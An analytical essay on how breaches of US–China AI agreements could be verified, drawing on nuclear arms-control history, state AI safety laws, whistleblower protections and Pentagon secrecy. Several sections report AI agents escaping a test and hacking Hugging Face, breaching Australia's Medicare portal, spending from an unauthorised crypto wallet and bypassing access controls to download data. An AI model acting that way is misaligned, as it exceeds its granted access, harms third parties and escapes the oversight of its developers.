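The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and Reagan reported in 1984 that several Soviet tests had likely exceeded the limit. Analysts estimated the size of the explosions from seismic waves, correcting for the difference between the rock at the Soviet test site and the rock in Nevada. Their correction was too small, so Soviet explosions looked bigger than they were. In 1987 American agencies split three to three on whether the Soviets had probably cheated, and Reagan sided with the three that thought so. The next year,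 American instruments measured an explosion at the Soviet site, and in 1990 George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge. Hafemeister, who led the State Department's technical work on testing in 1987, believes the accusation was partly a way to resist Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban.

The Soviets were partly to blame for American false alarms about violations. In a secret paper held at the Reagan Library, the White House complained that Moscow often refused to allow inspections or to stop encrypting missile test data when agreeing might have resolved American doubts. Soviet secrecy therefore caused false alarms as well as hiding violations, and an analyst who counts only the hidden violations overstates its value to Moscow.

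### American secrets

American U-2 planes flew over the Soviet Union for almost four years before most Americans learned of the flights. Soviet radar operators had tracked the planes from the start, and the story broke in May 1960 because the Soviets shot one down. During those years, the closed Soviet government knew more about a major American operation than the American public did.

A smaller case is closer to a concealed breach. After Nixon extended his renunciation to toxins in 1970 and ordered the destruction of American stocks, the Central Intelligence Agency kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin. A Senate investigation made this public in September 1975. American institutions exposed the violation, as the critics would predict, but only after five years, during which a rival relying on them would have learned nothing. The quantity was tiny and Nixon had not approved keeping it, so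 the case is weak evidence on whether a president could hide a large programme.

Koch and colleagues conclude from four cases that authoritarian governments are more prone to break arms agreements than democracies. They chose all four because someone had cheated, so they can't compare how often each kind of government cheats. And one of the four is Germany after the First World War, which was a democracy for most of the period and hid much of its rearmament.

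### "Anywhere, anytime"

For most of the Cold War the Soviets refused to let foreign inspectors onto their territory, and American officials could demand access without expecting to get it. This changed under Gorbachev. In 1987 the two governments were negotiating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles. American negotiators had called for short-notice inspections that became known as "anywhere, anytime".

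On 24 August 1987, a month after Gorbachev accepted a global ban on these missiles, Washington reduced its demands. According to Dewey, it had previously sought short-notice inspections at all facilities, but the new proposal covered only a handful of sites that each side had declared and selected in advance. Washington also dropped its demand for permanent monitors at the plants that made, repaired and stored the missiles.

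The administration's public reason was that a total ban needs less inspection than a ceiling, because any missile an inspector sees is a violation. That argument is sound, but American intelligence officials and defence contractors had also realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to enter secret American factories. The United States faced the trade-off between transparency and security that theorists usually associate with closed states, but only once the Soviet Union began to accept inspections.

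Two years earlier, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *The politics of verification* had questioned how far concerns about verification in these negotiations reflected a genuine wish for lasting agreements. The events of 1987 suggest that it is hard to judge how much a government wants inspections until its rival accepts them, though they do not prove that the American demands were insincere.

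The treaty the two leaders signed in December was still intrusive by any earlier standard. American inspectors watched the exit of a missile factory at Votkinsk and could X-ray the missiles leaving it. The Soviets destroyed 1,846 missiles, and 509 launchers for their main missile, the SS-20. American estimates had put the number of SS-20 launchers at 440, and Dewey had worried that there might be 800.

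The inspectors did not learn about 72 SS-23 missiles, a banned type, that the Soviets had supplied to three allies without declaring them. The Americans discovered this after East Germany announced in early 1990 that it was scrapping some of the missiles. According to Hafemeister, American negotiators had never asked about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss missiles that the United States controlled jointly with West Germany.

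### How well verification worked

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed the record of three kinds of nuclear agreement: bans on acquiring weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and test bans. For each kind, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failures and had caught the few known attempts at serious violations.

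Weaker verification systems did worse. International inspectors at first concentrated on the nuclear sites that countries had declared, and they repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite the inspections, governments gave the inspectors much stronger powers.

This is encouraging, but the word "known" matters, for the reason Katz gave. The SS-23s also slightly weaken the INF record, although it is debatable whether they count as a major failure. Baker's study covers only nuclear weapons. Including the biological convention would have added a failure that lasted most of two decades, though that treaty had almost no verification to test.

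*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uppsala University, quantifies that difference. It scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the number of checking mechanisms, how much inspectors can see, and whether a party can delay or refuse an inspection. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest at 58.69. The INF Treaty scored 53.74 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82. The 1992 Treaty on Open Skies, which put a version of Eisenhower's idea into practice among a larger group of countries, scored 36.47.

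Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but with so many exceptions that Wan and colleagues consider politics more important. The strongest systems came from negotiations in which both sides had similar reasons and similar power to demand access. The scores measure a treaty's design, using weights the researchers chose, so a treaty with 58 points doesn't necessarily catch more cheating than one with 36. By this measure, though, Moscow agreed to two of the three most intrusive systems on the list before the Soviet Union collapsed, after decades of refusing inspectors. Both agreements came under Gorbachev, when the country was already opening up, and China's leaders have made no comparable change.

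### How far the comparison with AI goes

A cap on training compute resembles the ABM Treaty's limit on radars, because both restrict the part of a system that is large and slow to build. A limit on using AI systems for AI research is more like the Biological Weapons Convention, since outsiders would again depend on someone inside to reveal a breach.

The first big difference is how quickly a violation could be completed. An 18-month delay in finding the Krasnoyarsk radar did little harm because the radar was still years from completion. In the same 18 months, a laboratory could finish six consecutive 90-day training runs. Monitoring construction sites would give more warning, but only of violations that required new construction.

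Weapons-grade uranium and plutonium were also unusually convenient for nuclear inspectors to count, because they are rare, give off radiation and are the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. AI chips are also difficult to make, but companies sell them by the million and they emit nothing distinctive. Baker proposes building verification mechanisms into the chips and having inspectors check them. He concludes that the foreseeable difficulties would then be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame. This conclusion depends on engineers developing inspection methods that protect secrets at an acceptable price, and on governments setting up at least a limited system in advance. Baker also thinks that governments are less willing to pay for verification of AI than of nuclear weapons, because AI security is a lower priority for them.

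The nuclear treaties also had a margin for error. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* explained that the permitted forces should be large enough that only a violation too big to hide could overwhelm them. With thousands of warheads on each side, a few dozen hidden missiles changed little. An AI agreement would have the same margin only if a small secret lead were also harmless, and people who expect AI systems to speed up their own development think such a lead could grow quickly.

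Governments built the strong nuclear verification systems in stages. Inspectors began with research reactors and later covered whole countries, and the Americans and Soviets tried out inspections on medium-range missiles before applying them to long-range ones. Baker recommends the same approach for AI, starting with a modest system that governments can expand. The nuclear powers took decades to build their systems, and they had time to learn from failures such as Iraq because every weapons programme that escaped the early inspectors ended or was discovered before it produced a bomb.

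## How an American breach would become public

The Central Intelligence Agency kept its forbidden shellfish toxin for five years before a Senate investigation exposed it. A breach at an AI developer would have to become public in a similar way. Someone inside would have to know about it and be willing to tell a reporter, a regulator, a court or a member of Congress. The recipient would then have to make the account public, and somebody would have to check it. The breach stays hidden if any step fails, and each step adds delay.

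### Who can talk, and to whom

A laboratory could hardly hide a large training run from its own engineers, who schedule the chips and watch for faults. Whether they speak up depends partly on what they could lose. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, risking nearly $2 million in vested equity. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI backed down because of press coverage, and the law gave him little protection. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were still legal.

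The same gap would affect an agreement with China. An engineer who revealed that a company had exceeded an agreed compute cap might not be reporting a violation of any American law unless Congress or a state had enacted the cap.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on frontier developers, partly closed the gap. It bars a developer from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, whether or not the developer's conduct is illegal. If the employee shows that retaliation probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

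But SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed the group. An engineer who runs a training cluster would probably not qualify, and would have only the ordinary right to report violations of the law. SB 53 also protects only reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper, which is how Beijing would most easily find out about a breach.

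Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the executive's coworkers will draw their own conclusions about speaking up.

Some insiders speak out anyway. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in a public post. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The post went viral, but the accusation was too general for a foreign government to check.

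Courts can make a company hand over documents that nobody has leaked, but only if someone sues. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties, so an outsider who suspects a breach can't use that law to obtain a company's logs. Other laws may allow this. In September, after Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow their development of more capable models, four chatbot subscribers filed a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had broken antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown. If the case gets far enough that the companies must hand over internal documents, those documents could show whether they really slowed down, though probably long after a rival needed to know.

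### What developers have to report

Federal law adds little. On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. It commits the companies to internal controls, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Republican senators had blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills. A bipartisan House bill would introduce audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*), and Democrats in both chambers proposed further measures in October (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). None of these proposals is law, and neither is the proposed federal protection for AI whistleblowers.

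According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, three states have therefore set what amounts to a national standard. Only California's law is in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. All three laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about a third of the operations used in the earlier example's ninety-day run. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

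The table lists the main terms. The New York column follows the text from the New York State Senate (2026), and the comparison of audits and whistleblower rules follows Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | Already in force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
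| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours, on the same basis |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Same | Same |
| First anonymised public report | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Whistleblower protection | Safety staff | None | Safety staff |
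| Independent audits | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |

Earlier drafts of the New York law included audits and whistleblower protection, but legislators dropped both, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

The deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", which all three laws define in the same narrow way. The term covers loss of control of a model, or tampering with or theft of its parameters, if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, defined as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The only trigger that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

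In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

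When a developer does file a report, the public can't request it. California exempts incident reports, summaries about internal use and employees' complaints from its public records law. The state may pass incident reports and complaints to the federal government, but everyone else has to wait for the anonymised annual report. New York has similar exemptions, and Illinois also exempts some sensitive information from its Freedom of Information Act, according to *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements*. California officials could therefore know about a breach for months, and even report it to the federal government that had made the pledge, without Beijing hearing of it.

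The laws only partly cover internal deployment. Large developers have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A developer in California can set its own reasonable schedule for these summaries, while New York and Illinois have to agree to any change to the schedule. Developers have to publish a transparency report only when they release a model to others, and it does not have to include how much compute they used.

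SB 53 is weakest where a federal agency is involved. It excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a first step that trusts companies to disclose evidence and gives public bodies the power to verify it. It says California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In September the state passed laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register auditors. Illinois will go further in 2028 by requiring companies to publish redacted audits. However, those auditors will check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, which need not mention any promise to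 China.

### Ninety-seven days to disclose the Medicare breach

The best-documented American disclosure of 2026 shows how long each step can take, although it concerned an accident rather than a broken pledge. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI did not notice at the time. After the Hugging Face hack in July, the company reviewed what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and its security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

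On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office did not hear of it until nine days after the email. The Australian government then revealed the breach, which Coker (2026) reported on 24 September in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

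That report came 97 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the breach and another 29 to tell the victim, and the public heard 14 days later. OpenAI later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

The state laws would probably not have helped. Nobody died or was injured, so the breach, like the Hugging Face hack, seems to fall below the reporting threshold. If it had qualified, a developer that discovered it on 12 August would have had until 27 August to report it under California's rule, or 15 August under New York's. Both deadlines run from discovery, so they would not have shortened the first 54 days. The reports would also have gone to an American state instead of Australia.

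Most of the detail about who knew what came from Australian institutions. On 23 November, five months after the breach, a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had the same email and its own server logs, and could have kept both secret. Other countries might then never have heard of the incident, but China would have known, which is what matters for enforcing an agreement between the United States and China.

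### Nineteen published incidents and many more unpublished ones

OpenAI also set up a public page for cases of agents misbehaving. It published six on 16 September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). These were the first under what *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) called a new disclosure framework. By 16 October the page listed 19 cases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The most recent had happened on 6 October, so OpenAI published it within ten days, but most dated from May or June and had taken months to come out.

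The last four incidents to appear had all happened in June, roughly four months earlier, and OpenAI had learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent money from it. In another, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. An automated grader marked some of that agent's answers correct. Even a company that wants to be open can't promptly notify anyone of incidents it takes months to discover.

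OpenAI volunteered these reports, which supports the critics' picture of American openness, but it also decided what to include. By 26 September it had warned more than 100 organisations about misaligned agent activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Axios reported that day that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes (quoted in Parekh, *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, 2026). Many of these may be trivial, but the 19 are clearly a small selection. Amrom Katz's point about Soviet cheating also applies to the measured delays, which come only from incidents that somebody eventually published.

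On 29 September, according to Lau and colleagues, The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had warned managers that nobody was supervising model tests closely enough, and that executives had dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. These incident reports would not normally include such warnings, and can describe what an agent did without mentioning them. Outsiders would need this kind of evidence to prove that a company knowingly broke a pledge, and the company would have every reason to withhold it.

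### Which pledges these routes could check

These routes are best suited to exposing a breach of the incident notification pledge. If an incident harms someone outside the company, the Medicare case suggests that the victim might learn of it in about three months and the public soon afterwards. Because the pledge calls for notification within days, disclosure this slow could expose a breach only in retrospect, and only if documents also showed when the American government found out. An incident that affected only the developer's own servers might become public only if the company published it or an employee leaked it.

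A breach of the compute cap would probably leak eventually, because a large run involves many people. A reasonable guess is that the leak would take a few months to a year if the company acted without government help, though no case has tested this. A ninety-day run could be over by then. The state laws would do little to reveal a breach, since they do not require developers to announce a run or its size. When OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September, SB 53 did not require it to tell anyone if it resumed. But a false public statement that the pause was continuing might have broken the law's ban on misleading claims about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

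The quarterly summaries on internal use are the closest thing to a check on the limit on AI systems doing AI research, but they are confidential and cover assessments of catastrophic risk, not the share of research that AI systems perform. Engineers would know roughly how much of their work the models had taken over, but a leaker would need usage logs to prove it, and the company could dispute how the work should be counted. In September Anthropic promised outside evaluators embedded access to its systems, and OpenAI said it would match the commitment. They could detect a breach within weeks if they saw the right logs, but the other government would benefit only if the evaluators were free to report their findings.

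An American breach of the pledge on nuclear decisions could stay secret for years, because none of the state laws would expose it and anyone who gave a reporter the classified evidence would risk prosecution.

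## What the United States keeps secret

Each of those routes requires an insider who is free to talk or a document that someone can demand. Both are scarce for classified American military and intelligence AI programmes, because officials who discuss them risk prison. They are also scarce for unannounced models, which American developers can train and use internally before anyone outside has heard of them.

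### What the Pentagon publishes

The Pentagon publishes its main rules for military AI. Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let their users exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain new designs before development and again before fielding. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of American nuclear policy, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise is close to the sample pledge on nuclear decisions.

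A foreign reader can't see whether officials follow these rules. The Pentagon does not routinely publish the results of its weapons reviews, and the deputy secretary can waive a review when the military need is urgent.

Spending is partly visible. Each working day, the Pentagon announces new contracts worth $7.5 million or more. In June 2025 it announced an agreement worth up to $200 million for OpenAI to build prototypes for warfighting and office work, and Anthropic, Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling a month later. The intelligence agencies reveal much less. For 2024 they disclosed only two totals, $76.5 billion for national programmes and $29.8 billion for military ones, with no figure for AI. A hundred thousand AI chips at, say, $30,000 each would cost $3 billion, which is under 3% of the combined budget. Such a purchase could easily be hidden in the budget, though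 the chip supplier would still know about it and the site would still need about 130 megawatts.

Civilian agencies publish yearly inventories of how they use AI, and the 2024 edition listed more than 1,700 uses. The Pentagon does not have to list its individual uses, and the intelligence agencies are exempt. When Joe Biden issued a memorandum on AI and national security in October 2024, he published most of it but classified an annex.

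### The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), between 2024 and 2026 the American developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta went from banning military uses to seeking defence partnerships. Outsiders would not normally see the limits that a developer writes into a defence contract. Some of Anthropic's became public in early 2026 because the company and the Pentagon fell out over them.

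Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's new name for the defense secretary), ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. By 15 February a senior official was telling reporters that the Pentagon might cut Anthropic off. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported the threat and said that the Pentagon was pressing four developers to accept the new terms, even for weapons development and intelligence collection.

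On 24 February Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to agree, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic publicly refused. Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Pushes Back on Pentagon Pressure to Loosen AI Use Restrictions*. Donald Trump and Hegseth then announced the break with Anthropic in social media posts quoted by Built In, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

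Anthropic sued, which put more of the story on the public record. A federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

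A foreign government could therefore learn within about two months of Hegseth's order which uses Anthropic had ruled out, what the Pentagon wanted instead and which competitors had agreed. That is real openness, and it supports the critics. But the information came out because Anthropic and the Pentagon were fighting and each wanted public support. If a company and the Pentagon had agreed to break a pledge, neither would have had a reason to brief reporters.

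The dispute also revealed much more about the terms for using Claude than about how the military used it. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), tensions deepened because American forces had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon claimed that an Anthropic executive had raised concerns, but Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation. The dispute produced no public record of what Claude did in the raid.

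Anthropic may not know either. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) describes an April court filing in which the company said that it can't see or control its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, and that it has no "kill switch". An engineer at an AI developer might notice a forbidden training run, but only people with security clearances would see a forbidden military use.

The understandings on AI that the United States and China have reached so far are not American law. A military use that broke one of them could therefore still be lawful, and the supplier's contract, which permits "any lawful use", would then allow it.

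### Almost twelve years of phone records

A National Security Agency (NSA) programme shows how long the United States can keep a large secret. In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, George W. Bush authorised the agency, which intercepts foreign communications, to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said.

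USA Today reported the outline of the programme in May 2006. Two of the phone companies it named denied its account of their involvement, and the government did not confirm the story. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. That June the Guardian proved the programme existed by publishing a secret court order that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked.

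A credible report thus took about four and a half years to appear, and a document proving it took almost twelve. These delays imply a low probability of detection. If a secret programme has the same chance of exposure every year, and exposure takes 11.7 years on average, the chance that proof emerges within the first year is about 8%. If an unconfirmed newspaper report counts as exposure, the average falls to 4.6 years and the chance rises to about 20%, the same as the invented figure for a Chinese breach in the opening example of this discussion.

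One case can't establish how often secret programmes are exposed. The phone programme is famous because it came out, and any programme that is still secret is missing from the sample, so the true rate could be lower. The rate could also be much higher for breaches of a compute cap, because satellites can photograph a data centre but not call records.

Defenders of the first premise can reply that many people know about even classified programmes, including judges and members of Congress. That was true of the phone programme. From 2006, more than a dozen judges on the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved it, the intelligence committees received briefings, and phone companies handed over the records. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about the programme, warned in 2011 that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the law, but secrecy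 rules prevented him from explaining what he meant. American institutions oversaw the programme, but outsiders learned almost nothing from that oversight.

The number of people who know a secret matters less than how willing each of them is to reveal it. If N people know and each independently has a chance q of leaking proof within a year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

With a thousand people and a q of one in a thousand, this comes to 63%. If the threat of prison cuts q to one in ten thousand, the result falls to about 10%.

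The reply is stronger over a longer period. After Snowden's leak, an appeals court ruled that the phone programme was illegal, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. A president planning to break an AI pledge would have to expect something similar eventually. A secret programme to train frontier models might leak sooner than the phone programme did, since it would probably need engineers from the commercial laboratories, who are less used to keeping government secrets. But Beijing would want to know about a violation within months, and nothing in the NSA case suggests that courts or Congress would expose one that quickly.

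### Models that only their makers use

A private company can keep a model secret without classifying anything. It trains the model on chips it already owns or rents, which may take a few months. Staff then test and refine the model and give it access to the company's code and computers, so that it can write software, run experiments and help build its successor. The company decides separately whether to sell access, and may do so much later or never. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for seven months almost nobody outside the company could examine one of the world's most capable models.

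Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, studied this period of private use in 2025. It found that rules for internal deployment appeared to be absent, and it was most concerned about two dangers. A model with harmful goals might corrupt the AI research it was helping with, so that the company lost control of later systems. Alternatively, a company's leaders might use powerful private models to gain influence that nobody outside could detect or check. Both dangers come from a lack of outside observers, which would also help a company conceal a breach. State laws have since begun to require confidential summaries of some internal risks.

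Outsiders often learn about an internal model when its developer announces something the model has done. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased Claude model had produced a new mathematical result while working on the Riemann hypothesis, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026).

Anthropic made a second disclosure in October. An internal Claude model had found a faster method for solving 3-SAT than most researchers had thought possible. 3-SAT is a standard computer science problem in which the task is to determine whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true at once. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) dates the discovery to 16 October and Anthropic's announcement to 26 October. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits "an internal research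 Claude model".

The announcement came only ten days after the result. The dates show that Anthropic had a very capable research model by the middle of October, but not when it trained the model, how much compute it used or what else the model was working on. A government checking a pledge would need those facts.

Anthropic also had little reason to hold this result back. Voss notes that the new method beats trying every possibility only on problems with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables, so it has no practical use for now. A method for breaking codes would be more sensitive. On 30 November Nadim Kobeissi, the cryptographer who created the encrypted chat app Cryptocat, wrote that he had seen an unreleased Anthropic paper with a major code-breaking result. He said it appeared to have come entirely from prompting Claude, according to Raw Story's *'Very significant': Cryptographer claims he's seen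 Anthropic's AI code-breaking paper* (2026). This is one person's account, but if he is right, Anthropic was holding back a dangerous result that an outsider was already discussing, and rivals would know that the paper existed but not necessarily what was in it.

A foreign analyst who judges American laboratories by their announcements would thus tend to see the harmless achievements first.

### How much American developers disclose

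*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a more systematic view than company announcements. It scored 13 developers on whether they had disclosed each of 100 facts about how they build, test and distribute their main model. Two researchers scored each item separately, and the companies could contest the results. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, partly because the researchers had changed many of the questions and made some stricter. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Anthropic was among those that did not agree.

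The American companies' scores appear below, with the number of the nine questions about compute that each answered adequately.

| Company | Overall score (of 100) | Compute questions (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 9 |
| Writer | 72 | 9 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 1 |
| Amazon | 39 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 0 |
| Meta | 31 | 2 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 |

Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute their final training runs used. IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million and Writer put its at $7–8 million, so both would fall far below a cap on frontier training. The companies whose models probably used the most compute revealed the least about it.

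The two Chinese developers in the index, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored 32 and 26 overall, below most of the American companies. But DeepSeek answered four of the nine questions on compute, more than any American company except IBM and Writer. It disclosed the hardware it had used and the length of the final run, neither of which OpenAI or Anthropic disclosed. With those two facts and a guess about efficiency, an outsider can estimate the size of the run by the multiplication described earlier. The American companies' advantage is greatest on matters such as usage data and accountability, which are of little help in checking whether anyone has broken a compute cap.

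The index covers models current in May 2025 and measures what companies disclose voluntarily. A leak or a lawsuit could reveal far more about OpenAI than the company publishes. The critics' first premise depends on these involuntary disclosures because the voluntary ones are inadequate.

Involuntary transparency depends on employees who know what is happening. A large laboratory has hundreds of them, they change jobs often, and they don't face prison for describing a training run, so a company's secrets should be easier to uncover than the NSA's. But that could change as models take over more of the work. The website that hosts the 3-SAT paper labels it as mainly AI-generated text, of which humans understand "some parts". If agents design the experiments, run them and read the results, fewer people need to know what a project is for. A company that broke the limit on AI research would therefore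 have fewer employees who could describe the breach in detail, although many would still notice that their own jobs had changed.

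## Company filings on AI spending

A company that keeps its model private may still have to disclose its spending. Many AI developers and their suppliers raise money from public investors, and securities law requires them to publish part of their accounts.

### What a listed company has to publish

Before selling shares to the American public, a company files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), containing audited accounts and a list of its main risks. Once listed, it files an audited annual report, three quarterly reports and prompt notices of major events. It must also explain large upcoming cash needs, so investors often learn about data centres before they are built. Foreign companies with American listings file annual reports but not the standard quarterly ones. Hong Kong requires annual and half-yearly results, and prompt disclosure of information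 likely to move the share price.

What else a company must disclose depends mainly on materiality. In 1976 the Supreme Court defined a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Under a later ruling, the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its size. Both tests concern the value of the shares, so a foreign government's interest in a fact doesn't affect whether it is material.

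A forbidden training run could easily be too small to require disclosure. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, ninety days on a hundred thousand chips would cost about $650 million, or 0.4% of the $170 billion that Microsoft expects to invest in 2026. No SEC rule makes a company list its training runs, its models' abilities or its record of keeping safety pledges. A company that told investors it was respecting a compute cap while breaking it would risk a fraud case, but one that said nothing might not. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that, under the main anti-fraud rule, investors can sue over an omission only if it makes another statement misleading.

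American securities law also has an exemption for matters of national security. With presidential authority, the head of a federal agency can issue a written directive that excuses a company from normal bookkeeping duties. George W. Bush delegated that authority to the director of national intelligence in May 2006. Outsiders can't tell how often anyone has used it.

### The four biggest American spenders

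Capital spending covers long-lived purchases such as buildings, servers and chips. The four largest American spenders reported these figures for July to September 2026, together with their plans for the year.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
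| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |

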